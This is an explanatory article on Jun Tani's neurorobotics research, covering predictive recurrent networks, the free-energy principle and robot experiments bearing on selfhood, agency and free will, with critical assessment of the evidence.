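# Jun Tani's robot studies of selfhood, free will and consciousness

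## Who is Jun Tani, and why does he study the mind by building robots?

Jun Tani is a Japanese engineer and cognitive scientist who heads the Cognitive Neurorobotics Research Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). Since the 1990s he and his colleagues have built robots whose neural networks learn to predict what the robot will sense next, and which revise themselves when the prediction fails. He uses these robots to study philosophical questions such as what a self is, where free will comes from, and why people do some things consciously and many others without noticing. He proposes that consciousness arises, and a self becomes noticeable, when what an agent expects conflicts with what it encounters.

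He came to these questions from industry. Tani's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a degree in mechanical engineering from Waseda University in 1981, followed by nine years as an engineer at Chiyoda, a company that builds chemical plants. While there he took two master's degrees at the University of Michigan. He joined Sony as a researcher in 1990, moved to Sony Computer Science Laboratories in 1993, and finished a doctorate in electrical engineering at Sophia University in 1995. From 2001 to 2012 he led a laboratory at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan. He was then a professor of electrical engineering at KAIST in Korea for five years, and he has been a full professor at OIST since September 2017. His research continues, and OIST's *Recent Presentations* (2026) lists a May 2026 talk at KAIST on how higher cognition develops from a robot's repeated interaction with the world.

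### The machines he rejects

Tani's work began as a reaction to two ways of building intelligent machines. In the older one, symbolic AI, a programmer gives the machine symbols for things and rules for combining them, which the machine uses to plan. The standing objection is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. A program can have the symbol "cup" and many rules linking it to "coffee" and "table", but nothing in the program connects these symbols to real objects, so they have meaning only for the programmer. In the third part of *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure Essential to Consciousness*, White and Tani (2017) connect the problem with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding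 the questions or the answers.

Tani adds an engineer's objection of his own. In *脳型ロボット研究に基づく意識及び自由意志の統合的な理解* (roughly, "An integrated understanding of consciousness and free will from brain-inspired robotics"), presented at a symposium on the philosopher Henri Bergson, Tani (2017) starts from the fact that the mind's expectations and the world often disagree and have to settle somewhere in between. He describes this as a shoving match in which one side pushes and the other gives a little, then pushes back. Giving a little means moving a short distance, which a symbol cannot do. "Cup" can turn into "jug" or stay "cup", with no halfway point unless somebody supplies a measure of distance. Tani concludes that a model of the mind needs a space with distances in it, as the physical world has, and that a neural network provides one because its state is a list of continuously varying numbers.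 He accepts that people think by combining reusable parts, but holds that continuous dynamics can produce the combinations without any program of explicit symbols.

The argument is stronger against bare symbols than against some other approaches, because a program that attaches a probability to each symbol can also shift by degrees. Tani (2009) answered this point in *Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality*, arguing that both symbol systems and probabilistic models require someone to divide the continuous flow of sensation into discrete states beforehand, and that this division is arbitrary. That criticism was fair to many probabilistic models of the time, but it does not apply to all of them. One of Tani's own later networks is both probabilistic and continuous.

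The other tradition had already thrown the symbols out. From around 1990 roboticists such as Rodney Brooks connected sensors to motors through simple rules and let complicated behaviour arise from the robot's contact with its surroundings. Tani grants that the results are interesting to watch. One such robot seeks out light while dodging obstacles; another stops in front of a visitor and says hello. After a while, he writes in the 2009 paper, they come to seem "simply like steel balls in pinball machines", knocking against the pins until they drop out of play. (White and Tani quote this passage, but their notes wrongly credit it to Tani's *The Dynamical Systems Accounts for Phenomenology of Immanent Time* (2004). The page they cite, 421, is the first page of the 2009 paper.)

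Tani conjectures that the pinball robots lack subjectivity. He uses the word to mean an internal model that a robot develops gradually from its own experience of sensing and moving, and uses to anticipate and interpret the outcomes of its actions. He doubts that greater skill in movement or conversation would give the robots subjectivity. He is equally unimpressed by programs that pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because he thinks they are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

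This argument is weak because boredom depends on the spectator, who could tire of a machine with a rich inner life or stay fascinated by one with none. But the complaint does point to something an engineer can build. A reactive robot has a pathway from its senses to its actions. Tani's robots also have a pathway from expectation to the senses, and he studies how the two interact.

### Building a thing in order to understand it

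Tani had settled on this method by the time he wrote *An Interpretation of the "Self" From the Dynamical Systems Perspective: A Constructivist Approach* (Tani, 1998). A constructivist tries to understand a phenomenon by building a system that produces it. Tani gives his reason for working this way in the Bergson talk. Phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, depends on what a philosopher can think through in his head, and Tani suspects that the workings of a mind are several degrees more complicated than that. A large nonlinear system does things nobody would predict from its equations, so he runs the system and watches. He has come to regard the robots as his own "extended phenomenology". He credits the influence of Francisco Varela, the biologist who proposed in the 1990s that neuroscience and disciplined first-person description should constrain each other.

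Another reason, White and Tani argue, is that computational models let researchers inspect consciousness in ways that studying living brains alone does not. An experimenter can record every value in a robot's network at every step, restart the robot from the same state, change one number and run it again. No one can do this with a person, because even the best recordings sample only a small part of the brain, and a brain never returns to exactly the same state.

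How much this helps depends on the question. If an experimenter can trace a pattern in a robot's behaviour to a mechanism, then that mechanism is enough to produce the pattern. Whether brains use the same mechanism can only be settled by research on brains. Even a complete record of the robot's internal states is made from outside, so it does not by itself reveal whether the robot experiences anything. OIST's profile of Tani describes his aim in suitably modest terms, as providing "possible accounts" of hard problems by examining what emerges in robot experiments.

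### Prediction and error, over a cup of coffee

In what White and Tani call "Tani's favorite example", someone makes coffee while thinking about something else, sits down with the hot cup, and realizes they were hardly aware of making it. On another morning the milk spills over the rim, and they immediately notice the jug, their hand and the movement that went wrong. Most of Tani's technical terms can be illustrated with this example.

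A robot making coffee would have to keep track of which steps it had done, because the counter can look the same before and after the sugar goes in. Tani's robots do this with a recurrent neural network, whose present state depends on its earlier states as well as its current input, so it can learn sequences. At each step, the network predicts what the robot's camera will sense next and what position its joints will be in, which means it also predicts the robot's own movement. The network can also use its own predictions as input instead of sensory data and run through a whole sequence while the robot stands still, which Tani calls "mental rehearsing".

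Prediction error is the difference between the sensory input the network predicted and the input it received. The error stays small while the pouring goes well and jumps when the milk spills. Tani calls the flow of predictions from the network's internal state to the senses "top-down" and the flow of error back from the senses "bottom-up".

The network can respond to an error by learning, which means changing the strengths of its connections (its weights), usually over many repetitions. It can also leave the weights alone and change its internal state, so that the recent error shrinks. This is error regression. In simplified form, the error over the last few steps is

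E = Σ (s_t − p_t)²

where s_t is what the robot sensed at step t and p_t is what the network predicted. The computer works out how E would have changed if the internal state h at the start of those steps had been slightly different. It then moves h a small distance in the direction that lowers E, replacing h with h − α ∂E/∂h, where α sets the size of the move, and the network predicts forward again from the corrected state. This is also where Tani's demand for a space with distances does its work, since the procedure needs small changes to be possible.

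Tani gives the example of a person who reaches for a white rice cake on a table, feels something warm and furry, and lets go of what turns out to be a mouse. The error changes both what the person thinks the object is and what they intend to do. Tani places the present moment between the correction, which concerns the past, and the new prediction, which concerns the future.

The same idea appears in a more general form in the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living systems perceive and act so as to keep a quantity called free energy low. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, which here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to what the agent senses. The less probable a sensation is, the more surprising it is. Agents reduce free energy because they can rarely calculate surprise directly. If the model assumes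 bell-shaped noise of a fixed size in the senses, the part of free energy that measures the fit to sensation is the squared error above, apart from constants. A person can reduce free energy by revising the expectation or by acting to change the sensation, for example by tipping the jug upright.

In *Studies of Cognitive Neurorobotics Based on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Tani follows Friston in tracing the idea behind the principle to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist who described perception as unconscious inference. Tani began his robot research without the principle. In his 1998 paper he already studied how top-down prediction interacts with bottom-up perception, while the first of his journal papers to name the free-energy principle in its title dates from 2022.

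He also has a reservation about it. If agents only avoid surprise, it is unclear why they do not find a dark room and stay there. White and Tani report the usual reply, that an agent in a complicated world gains more control in the long run by exploring. They still think something is missing, because a process that steadily reduces error settles into equilibrium and stops. They are interested in a system that keeps losing its fit with the world and finding it again.

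### What he takes from the philosophers

Tani calls himself an amateur in phenomenology, but he has drawn on it since the 1990s. He takes something different from each of his three main philosophers.

Tani takes a puzzle about time from Edmund Husserl. Experience is continuous, yet a person who recalls making coffee remembers a series of distinct events, such as picking up the cup, using the spoon and adding the milk. Husserl asked how these events arise from continuous experience. Tani connects this question with an observation from psychology. When people make small slips in everyday tasks, such as grasping the cup instead of the spoon, they tend to make them between units of action rather than within one. This suggests that skilled action is already divided into units before anyone describes it. In the 2004 article, Tani reports simulations in which a robot's network learned a continuous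 stream of sensation and movement as a set of reusable chunks, and he proposes this as a counterpart to Husserl's account. The simulations show that a network can divide a continuous stream into units, but they don't establish that the robot experiences time.

The example Tani uses most comes from Martin Heidegger. While the hammering goes well, a carpenter thinks of neither himself nor the hammer. When he misses the nail, he notices the two as separate things and wonders what went wrong. Tani reads the missed blow as a prediction error and concludes that the self exists as part of a smooth unity, but a person notices it only when the unity breaks. He sees the same pattern in the work of William James, the American psychologist who compared the stream of consciousness to the life of a bird, which alternates between flying and perching. The interpretation in terms of prediction error is Tani's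 own, and it fits poorly with Heidegger's aims. Heidegger was trying to get away from the picture of a subject facing an object, but Tani's diagrams put a subjective mind at the top and an objective world at the bottom. Tani concedes the difficulty in a footnote to the 2009 paper, where he says that he uses the terms to explain his ideas and that the distinction exists only for an outside observer.

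Tani draws on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that the body is the subject that perceives and acts, not an object steered by a separate mind. Tani takes from him the idea that mind and world become inseparable where they interact. In a robot, the expectation shapes the movement, the movement changes what the robot senses, and the resulting error changes the expectation. An observer therefore cannot explain what the robot does by looking only at the network or only at the surroundings.

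### *Exploring Robotic Minds*

Tani brought two decades of this work together in *Exploring Robotic Minds* (Tani, 2016), published by Oxford University Press. He argues that symbols and concepts can emerge in a neural system through repeated interaction between a top-down subjective view, which acts on the world, and the bottom-up recognition of the results. He also argues that the structure of this interaction, especially of its conflicts, offers a way to approach the problems of consciousness and free will. In *Exploring Robotic Minds by Predictive Coding Principle*, Tani (2017) presented the book to other researchers, including Friston, who replied with commentaries.

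The book has eleven chapters in two parts. The first part, "On the Mind", covers, in order, the symbolic view of cognition and its grounding problem, phenomenology, the brain, and the mathematics of systems that change over time, including its use in behaviour-based robotics. The second part, "Emergent minds", opens with Tani's proposal for robots with subjective views. He then describes experiments, first with robots that learn to predict the results of their own actions, and later with networks that use one mechanism to produce actions and to recognise them in others, and networks that divide a task between fast and slow levels. Tani discusses free will and the stream of consciousness in the third chapter, but leaves his experiments on free will until the tenth, after he has described these networks. In the last chapter, he asks how objective science and subjective experience bear on each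 other.

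## How do his robots learn to act, plan and use words?

Tani's first predictive networks controlled little more than whether a robot turned at a junction. Later ones moved a humanoid's arms through sequences of actions, estimated how reliable their own predictions were, and linked movements to short sentences.

### Yamabico

Between 1994 and 1997 Tani worked with Yamabico, a mobile robot that had to find its way around a space full of obstacles. Tani and White (2020) describe the set-up in *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*. A sensor measured distances in 24 directions, and a built-in program steered the robot towards the largest opening ahead. At each junction, where another opening appeared, the robot could stay on course or turn towards the new opening. By day the experimenter made these choices arbitrarily, and the robot recorded its sensor reading at each junction,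 the distance from the previous junction, and the choice. The battery lasted for about 200 junctions. While the robot recharged at night, a neural network learned from these records to predict what the robot would sense at the next junction after a given choice. Engineers call a network that predicts the result of an action a forward model.

Different junctions can look alike, so Yamabico had to pass several of them before the network's internal state reflected where the robot was. The experimenter then specified a goal by its sensor reading. The computer used the network to predict where imagined choices would lead, and adjusted the choices until the route was short and the predicted final reading matched the goal. Yamabico drove the routes this search found, including one it had never taken during exploration, which combined pieces of other journeys.

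Tani also had the network simulate thousands of random turns, and plotted its internal states. The points fell into separate clusters, one for each junction, and a point's place within its cluster depended on the route taken to that junction. The network had formed something like a diagram of junctions and links, although nobody had given it symbols for them. This was early support for Tani's view that continuous dynamics can combine reusable parts. The test was a favourable one, though, because the built-in program did the steering and left the network one either-or decision at a time.

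To handle more continuous streams of sensation, Tani and the roboticist Stefano Nolfi (1999) had several small recurrent networks compete to make the predictions. Each network came to specialise in one stretch of experience, and a higher network learned the order in which they took over.

In *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, Yamashita and Tani (2008) explain that separate expert networks face a conflict that adding more experts does not remove. Two similar movements should share an expert so that practice at one helps with the other, but keeping them cleanly divided requires different experts.

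### One network, many movements

The recurrent neural network with parametric biases (RNNPB) stores all its movements in the same weights. It has a few extra inputs, the parametric biases, whose values determine which movement it produces. In training, the computer adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error over all the example movements, and also adjusts a separate set of bias values for each example. Nobody has to decide in advance which values stand for which movement.

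To perform a movement, the robot holds the bias values at the learned setting. The network predicts the next joint angles, the motors move the joints to those angles, and the network predicts again. To recognise a movement, the computer uses error regression to shift the bias values until the predictions fit what the robot is watching. If the robot has learned the movement, the values therefore settle close to those that would produce it. Tani calls this a mirror property, after the mirror neurons in monkeys' brains that fire both when the animal acts and when it sees the same act. In an experiment by Masato Ito and Tani (2004), a human partner moving in time with a robot switched to another movement the robot had learned. The predictions failed, the bias values changed, and the robot switched to the new movement too.

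The bias values can also change without a partner. Ito and colleagues (2006) taught a humanoid to push a ball from hand to hand, and to grasp a ball at the centre, lift it and drop it. In the run that Tani and White describe, the ball bounced too hard off one hand during pushing and rolled to the centre. Prediction error rose, error regression moved the bias values to the setting for grasping, and the robot picked the ball up. Nobody had told it to switch, but tutors had taught it both behaviours, so only the timing of the switch was emergent.

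The computer minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that grows with the square of the bias values. Tani and White show that this sum equals Friston's free energy if all the distributions are bell-shaped with fixed widths. The penalty then acts as a prior expectation that the bias values are near zero.

### Fast units and slow units

One setting of the biases selects one movement, but most tasks need a series of movements and some memory of how far the series has got. Yamashita and Tani's solution was to make some units change more slowly than others. In their multiple-timescale recurrent neural network (MTRNN), each unit follows the rule

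u(t+1) = (1 − 1/τ) u(t) + (1/τ) × (weighted input)

where u is the unit's internal state, the weighted input is the sum of the signals reaching it, and τ is its time constant. A unit with a large τ keeps most of its old state at each step. Suppose the input stays fixed. In 10 steps a unit with τ = 5 covers 1 − (4/5)¹⁰ of the distance towards it, or about 89%, while a unit with τ = 70 covers 1 − (69/70)¹⁰, or about 13%. In the experiment 10 steps lasted a second and a half.

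The network had 180 units. A hundred handled predictions of vision and joint angles, 60 were fast (τ = 5) and 20 were slow (τ = 70). The inputs did not reach the slow units directly. An experimenter guided the hands of a Sony humanoid, about 50 cm tall, through five tasks. The robot had to move a block up and down three times, left and right three times, and backward and forward three times, touch it with one hand, and clap three times. For every task except clapping, it learned with the block in five positions. Yamashita and Tani trained the network five times from different random weights, and the robot succeeded in 99% of the tests on average.

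Activity in the fast units repeated with each lift of the block and shifted with the block's position. The slow units changed gradually over the whole task and hardly responded to the position. This suggested that the fast units held the movements and the slow units put them in order. To test this, Yamashita and Tani froze all the weights except those of the slow units' connections and taught the robot two new sequences, such as up and down followed by left and right. The robot learned both perfectly, and the fast units' patterns for each movement stayed much the same. When slow and fast units had the same time constant, errors were significantly higher, especially on the new sequences.

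This is good evidence that a division of labour can develop without a programmer assigning the parts. But Yamashita and Tani set the slow units' starting state to indicate the task, using the same state wherever the block was, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged the slow units to ignore position. They also taught the robot the new sequences, rather than having it invent them. Tani's group later used the design to study spontaneous choice, in *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, and to model psychiatric illness, in *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia*.

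### How much should a network trust its expectations?

These networks make one definite prediction at a time. That works badly when events are partly random, because a network that must predict heads or tails can't represent that a coin toss is random. Ahmadi and Tani (2018), in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition*, therefore added a small number of random units to the MTRNN and called the result PV-RNN. Each random unit has a mean and a spread, and the spread expresses uncertainty.

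The network computes two distributions for every random unit at every step. The prior is what it expects on the basis of its previous state. The posterior is its estimate once the prediction errors have had their effect. Training minimises

L = Σ [prediction error + w × D(posterior ‖ prior)]

summed over time. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and w is the meta-prior, a number chosen by the experimenter. For a single unit,

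D = log(σp/σq) + [(μp − μq)² + σq²] / (2σp²) − ½

where μp and σp are the mean and spread of the prior, and μq and σq those of the posterior. If both spreads are 1 and the means differ by 1, D is 0.5. If both spreads are 0.1 and the means still differ by 1, D is 50. Having to change its estimate costs the network far more when it was confident.

Ahmadi and Tani tried different values of w on a simple source that repeatedly produced a 1, then a 0, then a random digit with a 70% chance of being 1. They trained the network on ten sequences of 24 digits.

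When w was highest, at 0.1, the network kept the two distributions close together by shrinking both spreads almost to zero. It had in effect memorised the training sequences, and could reproduce them for 22 steps on average before making a mistake. When it ran freely, its output never settled into a repeating pattern. Ahmadi and Tani identified this as deterministic chaos, in which tiny differences grow so fast that the output looks random even though no chance is involved.

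With the lowest w, 0.0001, the prior was under so little pressure to learn that it stayed close to its random starting values, and the network got even the predictable digits wrong. An intermediate value of 0.025 gave by far the best match to the source's statistics, and the network was uncertain mainly where the source was random.

The best value of the meta-prior, w, depends on the task and the network's size. Ahmadi and Tani found it by trying several values, and training did not converge when the network had to learn w itself. This matters for Tani's later arguments about the self, which rely heavily on the meta-prior, because in these experiments a person chose how strongly the network would rely on its expectations. Ahmadi and Tani write that "our network is not a model of the brain" and that they only drew inspiration from theories of how brains predict.

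### Planning from the goal

Yamabico planned by searching through possible actions. This was manageable with one either-or choice at each junction, but an arm with eight joints can move in a vast number of ways. In *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, Matsumoto and Tani (2020) treated planning as the same kind of inference the network already used for perception. The computer gives PV-RNN the present situation as its first step and the desired situation as its last, and leaves the steps between them blank. With the weights fixed, it then adjusts the random units until the predicted sequence starts and ends with those situations. The divergence term keeps the sequence close to what the network has learned to predict. Because the predictions include joint angles, the finished sequence also serves as a movement plan.

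Matsumoto and Tani tested this on a simulated arm that had to pick up one of two blocks and put it on one of two discs, after training on 120 examples. The plans succeeded in 86% of attempts. A network with random units only at the first step succeeded in 68%, and a forward model like Yamabico's never succeeded, even though it predicted single steps almost as well as the others. Nothing restricted the forward model's search to sensible movements, so it could string together joint positions that reached the goal in its own predictions but were useless on the arm. Matsumoto and Tani accept that a learned preference for certain actions might fix this, so their result counts against unconstrained forward models more than against forward models in general. Success also fell to 52% when the meta-prior was too low and 61% when it was too high.

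The dependence on familiar movements limits the method. In a simpler test, Matsumoto and Tani trained a simulated agent on paths that forked towards a goal area on the left or right, then gave it goals between the two areas. It turned left at the fork and missed them. The method recombines habits and does not go far beyond them, so the word "habituated" in the paper's title is accurate.

Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, applied the approach to a physical humanoid robot. Their version also accepts goals that are processes, such as moving around an object, and can infer a goal by watching.

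### Words and actions

In 2005, Yuuya Sugita and Tani used parametric biases to link sentences with movements. One network produced words, another produced behaviour, and training pushed the two towards the same bias values. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues combined this idea with PV-RNN to find out whether a robot that has learned "grasp red" and "move blue left" can work out "move red left". *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025.

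Vijayaraghavan and colleagues recorded a robot arm handling coloured blocks, with 64 × 64 pixel video and joint angles. The full set had five nouns (the colours) and eight verbs (grasping, moving in four directions, and stacking on a green, blue or yellow block). The network trained on some of the 40 combinations and then had to plan the actions for the rest from the sentence alone. They repeated this with smaller vocabularies and with training on smaller shares of the combinations. The table gives the average error of the plans for unlearned combinations, with the number of trained combinations in brackets.

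| Vocabulary | Largest share trained (77–80%) | Middle share (60–66%) | Smallest share (33–40%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 nouns × 8 verbs | 0.036 (32) | 0.050 (24) | 0.071 (16) |
| 5 nouns × 6 verbs | 0.049 (24) | 0.060 (18) | 0.089 (12) |
| 5 nouns × 3 verbs | 0.062 (12) | 0.079 (9) | 0.107 (6) |
| 3 nouns × 3 verbs | 0.066 (7) | 0.090 (6) | 0.123 (3) |

For learned sentences with the blocks in new positions, the error stayed between 0.031 and 0.041. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that a larger variety of combinations improves generalization. The network's bias values for the different verbs formed a similar arrangement for each colour, and this pattern was more consistent when the vocabulary was larger.

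But the larger vocabularies also came with more training examples, and the figures do not separate the two effects well. With 24 trained combinations, the error is nearly the same for eight verbs as for six, and with 12 it is higher for six verbs than for three. Variety may still help, since the eight-verb network had 16 unlearned combinations to cover and the six-verb network only six, but the effect is less clear than reading down a column suggests.

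It is also hard to tell from the errors how often the arm would succeed. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared the plans with recordings and never ran them on the arm, and a plan that moves the wrong block can still have a low error. They warn that one wrong pixel could put the gripper several centimetres off. Each plan also took minutes to compute. They do report success rates for the reverse task, in which the network watched an action and named it. With the largest vocabulary and the largest share of combinations used in training, it named 71% of unlearned combinations correctly, close to the 72.5% it achieved on learned ones.

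*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) describes a simulated robot that learns by exploring instead of from recorded demonstrations. The robot resembles a small truck crane, with two wheels, a two-jointed arm, touch sensors and a 16 × 16 pixel camera. It receives commands such as "watch magenta pillar", each combining one of six verbs, six colours and five objects. It trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands. A simulated tutor rewarded it for carrying out the command, and whenever it achieved some other goal by accident, the tutor named that goal.

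The robot also received a reward for curiosity, which Tinker and colleagues define using the divergence between posterior and prior. The predicting part of the system learns to make this divergence small, while the part that chooses actions gets more reward when it is large. The robot therefore seeks out experiences that change its estimates. As its predictions improve, familiar experiences stop bringing this reward, and the robot has to find new ones.

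After 60,000 rounds of training, the robots carried out 85% of the commands they had never trained on. Robots without curiosity managed 41% after the same training and 81% after twice as much, so curiosity made learning much faster but wasn't necessary for it. When the vocabulary allowed only 48 possible sentences and the robots trained on a third of them as before, success on new commands fell to 29%. Again, the smaller vocabulary also meant fewer trained sentences, 16 instead of 60. Tinker and colleagues suggest that the experience a learner needs may grow with the total number of words across categories, not with the number of possible combinations. This would help explain how children learn so much from so few examples, but the idea needs tests that vary vocabulary and training separately.

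In another experiment, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" meant going near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of the ten robots began to get these right, then got worse as they picked up the general rule, and later recovered. Children go through something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. Recovery varied, with final success on the swapped commands ranging from 5% to 90%.

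### The contrast with large language models

Tani and his co-authors present this work as an alternative to large language models. Tinker and colleagues contrast infants, who generalize from little experience, with models that need billions of words. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues object that such models learn by passive exposure and "cannot access any sensorimotor patterns associated with words and sentences". Tani's robots learn to use a word as they learn the movements and sensations that go with it, which is his answer to the symbol grounding problem.

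The objection applies to models trained only on text. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues themselves cite systems such as Google's RT-2, which connects a language model to a robot's camera and motors, and they call the performance of such robots in real surroundings "incredible". The remaining difference is the order of learning. RT-2 uses knowledge from the web to control a robot, while Tani's robots learn words and actions together from scratch.

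His robots also learn much less efficiently than infants. Tinker and colleagues call the learning process in their study slow. It took 60,000 trials, or about a thousand for each trained sentence. The language consists of 180 commands with the same grammar, and the simulated arena contains only two objects at a time. At that size, researchers can analyze how the network represents a verb, which is what Tani wants from it. It is unknown whether the same mechanism would work with thousands of words.

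Other researchers have used parts of the method. Martin Butz's group in Tübingen, for example, used error regression in REPRISE, a simulated planning system. Citations don't reliably show independent use, because Tani co-authored some of the work led by others, such as a paper led by Tetsuya Ogata that the survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) cites.

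## What do the experiments show about self, agency and free will?

Tani distinguishes three kinds of self and connects each with one of his robots. The minimal self is set apart from its surroundings moment by moment, the social self appears in interactions with others, and the self-referential self can treat its own experience as an object. In his 2009 review of the experiments, Tani argues that all three depend on criticality, a state between order and disorder in which a small disturbance can have effects of any size.

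### The minimal self

Tani's 1998 paper used a wheeled robot with a camera on a rotating head. The robot followed the wall around a closed space with five landmarks (two coloured objects and three corners) while a recurrent network predicted what the next landmark would be and where it would appear. After every 15 landmarks, the network trained again on the new experience while rehearsing what it had already learned. When recent prediction errors were small, the computer gave expectation more influence over what the robot recognised and allowed less time for looking with the camera, and it did the reverse when errors were large.

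Tani ran the robot three times, for 105 landmarks or about 21 laps each time. Errors fell after the first training but never disappeared. In coherent phases, the robot travelled smoothly and the network's internal state repeated every five steps, matching the five landmarks. In incoherent phases, the predictions failed, the robot took a winding path and misread corners and objects, and the network's dynamics became irregular or chaotic. The robot switched back and forth between these phases although nothing in the workspace changed.

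Tani attributes the alternation to a feedback loop. As prediction errors shrink, the robot spends less time looking, so it has to turn its camera at almost exactly the right moment. Its expectations also become narrower, because it keeps learning from nearly identical laps. Looking less affects its steering, and the robot drifts. From its new position it misreads a landmark. The network then trains on experience that includes the misreading, which alters its memory and changes its predictions again. When the errors are large, the robot goes back to looking for longer and relying more on the camera.

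He compares this with a sandpile that Per Bak and colleagues simulated in 1987. Grains fall one at a time and the sides steepen until a single grain can set off an avalanche. Nobody can predict when a large avalanche will come, but the sizes follow a power law: their frequency falls as a fixed power of their size. The robot's growing strictness corresponds to the steepening slope.

Tani looked for criticality indirectly, by counting the steps between large prediction errors. He found many short gaps and a few long ones, roughly following a power law. But each of the three runs contained only 105 landmarks, which limited how long a gap could be, and many processes that are not critical look similar over so short a range. Tani also measured the time between errors rather than the size of avalanches, which is what Bak's law describes. He says that confirming the idea might take a larger dataset.

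Tani argues that in the coherent phase nothing separates the robot's expectations from the world. In the incoherent phase the expectations no longer match the world, as when Heidegger's carpenter misses the nail, and he claims that the robot's "self-consciousness" arises at that moment. The experiment does show a boundary that comes and goes in the dynamics, but an observer draws that boundary, and nothing in the network represents the robot as one thing among others. Some of the instability was also built in, since Tani had programmed the robot to look less carefully whenever it was doing well. The unpredictable timing of the failures emerged from the way that rule combined with steering and memory.

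Tani and White later restated the idea using the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's account of the minimal self, the basic sense of self that remains without anything inessential. Gallagher divides it into a sense of ownership (I am the one undergoing this) and a sense of agency (I am the one causing it). Tani and White propose that this self is present but implicit while action goes smoothly, and becomes an object of consciousness when an error forces a correction. This version is closer to what philosophers mean by a minimal self, but it is harder to test because no measurement on the robot can distinguish an implicit self from no self.

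### The social self

To study the social self, Tani used the Sony humanoid that could switch between learned movements by following a partner. It had learned four arm movement patterns with an RNNPB, the network whose bias values select a movement. Five people who did not know the patterns each spent an hour trying to find as many movements as possible that they could perform in sync with the robot.

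People who only followed the robot usually failed to settle into a pattern, because their unpredictable movements kept disturbing its bias values. People who insisted on a movement of their own also failed, unless the robot happened to have learned it. Most participants eventually found all four patterns by alternating between the two strategies. They told Tani in interviews that they followed when the robot's movement came close to theirs, and tried something new when the two could not synchronise.

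At the start of the hour, neither side could predict the other. Synchrony then kept forming and breaking down, and most participants said that during this period they occasionally felt the robot had a "will" of its own. By the end, people could make the robot switch patterns whenever they wanted. Tani concludes that people perceive a self in another when its behaviour is partly predictable and partly not. A partner they can predict perfectly may seem like part of themselves. He suggests that understanding other minds may consist less in predicting them than in knowing that they are only sometimes predictable.

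This is a good hypothesis, and of the three experiments this one comes closest to measuring what Tani wants to explain, because he asked people what they felt. But they reported their impressions of the robot, so the result is about how people attribute selves, not whether the robot had one. Tani again explains the middle period by criticality, but gives no interval counts this time. The experiment also had only five participants and no comparison with a robot that switched movements at random.

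Tani cites a study by the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen that suggests a better test. When infants and mothers interacted over television monitors, the infants joined in with a live mother but not with a recording of her. If people also felt a will in a recording of the robot, unpredictability alone would explain the impression. If they did not, the robot's responses to them must matter too. Tani's group continues to study physical interaction between people and robots, using the free-energy principle in *Shall We Dance?* (Hashimoto, Tani and Kasahara, 2026).

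### The self-referential self

The third robot was an arm with four joints and a camera that located an object and the arm's tip. Tani taught it seven sequences made from seven movements, such as approaching the object, pushing it to the left and returning home, without marking where one movement ended and the next began. The robot had two networks. The lower one was an RNNPB modified to push each bias value towards 0 or 1, so that a change of movement appeared as a flip in these values. The higher one learned to predict when the next flip would come and which pattern of values would follow.

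After training, most flips occurred at the joins between movements, and most movements had their own bias pattern, although the network split some into fragments. The sequences branched at these joins. After approaching the object, the arm sometimes pushed it and sometimes went home, so the lower network could not predict the next movement, and the resulting error shifted the bias values. Tani and White expect that a robot taught a single fixed sequence would learn it as one chunk.

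Tani thinks this could explain how continuous experience becomes something a self can describe. In the phrase "do mi so", each note leads us to expect the next. Husserl held that the present we experience includes both the note just gone and the note to come. Tani proposes that this present ends where prediction fails, such as when a new phrase begins. The higher network can then treat the pieces of experience as objects and arrange them into a history of events. It loses detail, as people do when they remember making coffee as a few distinct steps.

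He then admits that this isn't yet a genuine self-referential self. The pieces were "just constituted in a static way", by information flowing upwards. He argues that the system lacks a two-way struggle in which the higher network's plans and the errors from below change each other while the robot acts.

In a further experiment, a robot arm learned to reach repeatedly for an object in the centre, and to make a C-shaped movement if the object was on the left. Tani moved the object from the centre to the left during the reaching task. For 20 steps the arm did neither task properly. Its plan for future steps alternated between the two tasks, and the bias values for the most recent steps also changed. In five repetitions with the same settings, this period lasted from 10 steps to more than 30, and once the arm knocked the object off the table.

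Tani suggests that genuine self-referential selves "could finally appear" in such critical conditions. Five trials of varying length are weak evidence of criticality. The confusion also appeared only within a limited range of k, a parameter that sets the balance between expectation and error. The experimenters had to choose a value in that range, whereas a sandpile reaches its critical slope without outside adjustment.

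None of the objects the higher network handled stood for the arm itself, either. They were movements such as "approach object". The model offers a mechanism for dividing experience into parts that can be recombined, which a self-referential self would presumably need, but it doesn't explain how one of those parts comes to be "me". Tani and White later linked the same mechanism to Gallagher's narrative self, the stories people tell about themselves and others tell about them. A robot that can recombine its experience can rehearse its past and simulate futures that never happen. They accept that telling a story would also require language.

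### Is unpredictable behaviour free?

People can act differently in what looks like the same situation, without any outside prompt. Jun Namikawa, Ryunosuke Nishimoto and Tani modelled this in *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour* (2011). They taught a humanoid robot sequences in which each movement followed the last with a certain probability. The robot's MTRNN, the network with fast and slow units, learned to switch between movements with roughly those probabilities. Deterministic chaos in the slow units determined the next movement, provided the time constants were suitable.

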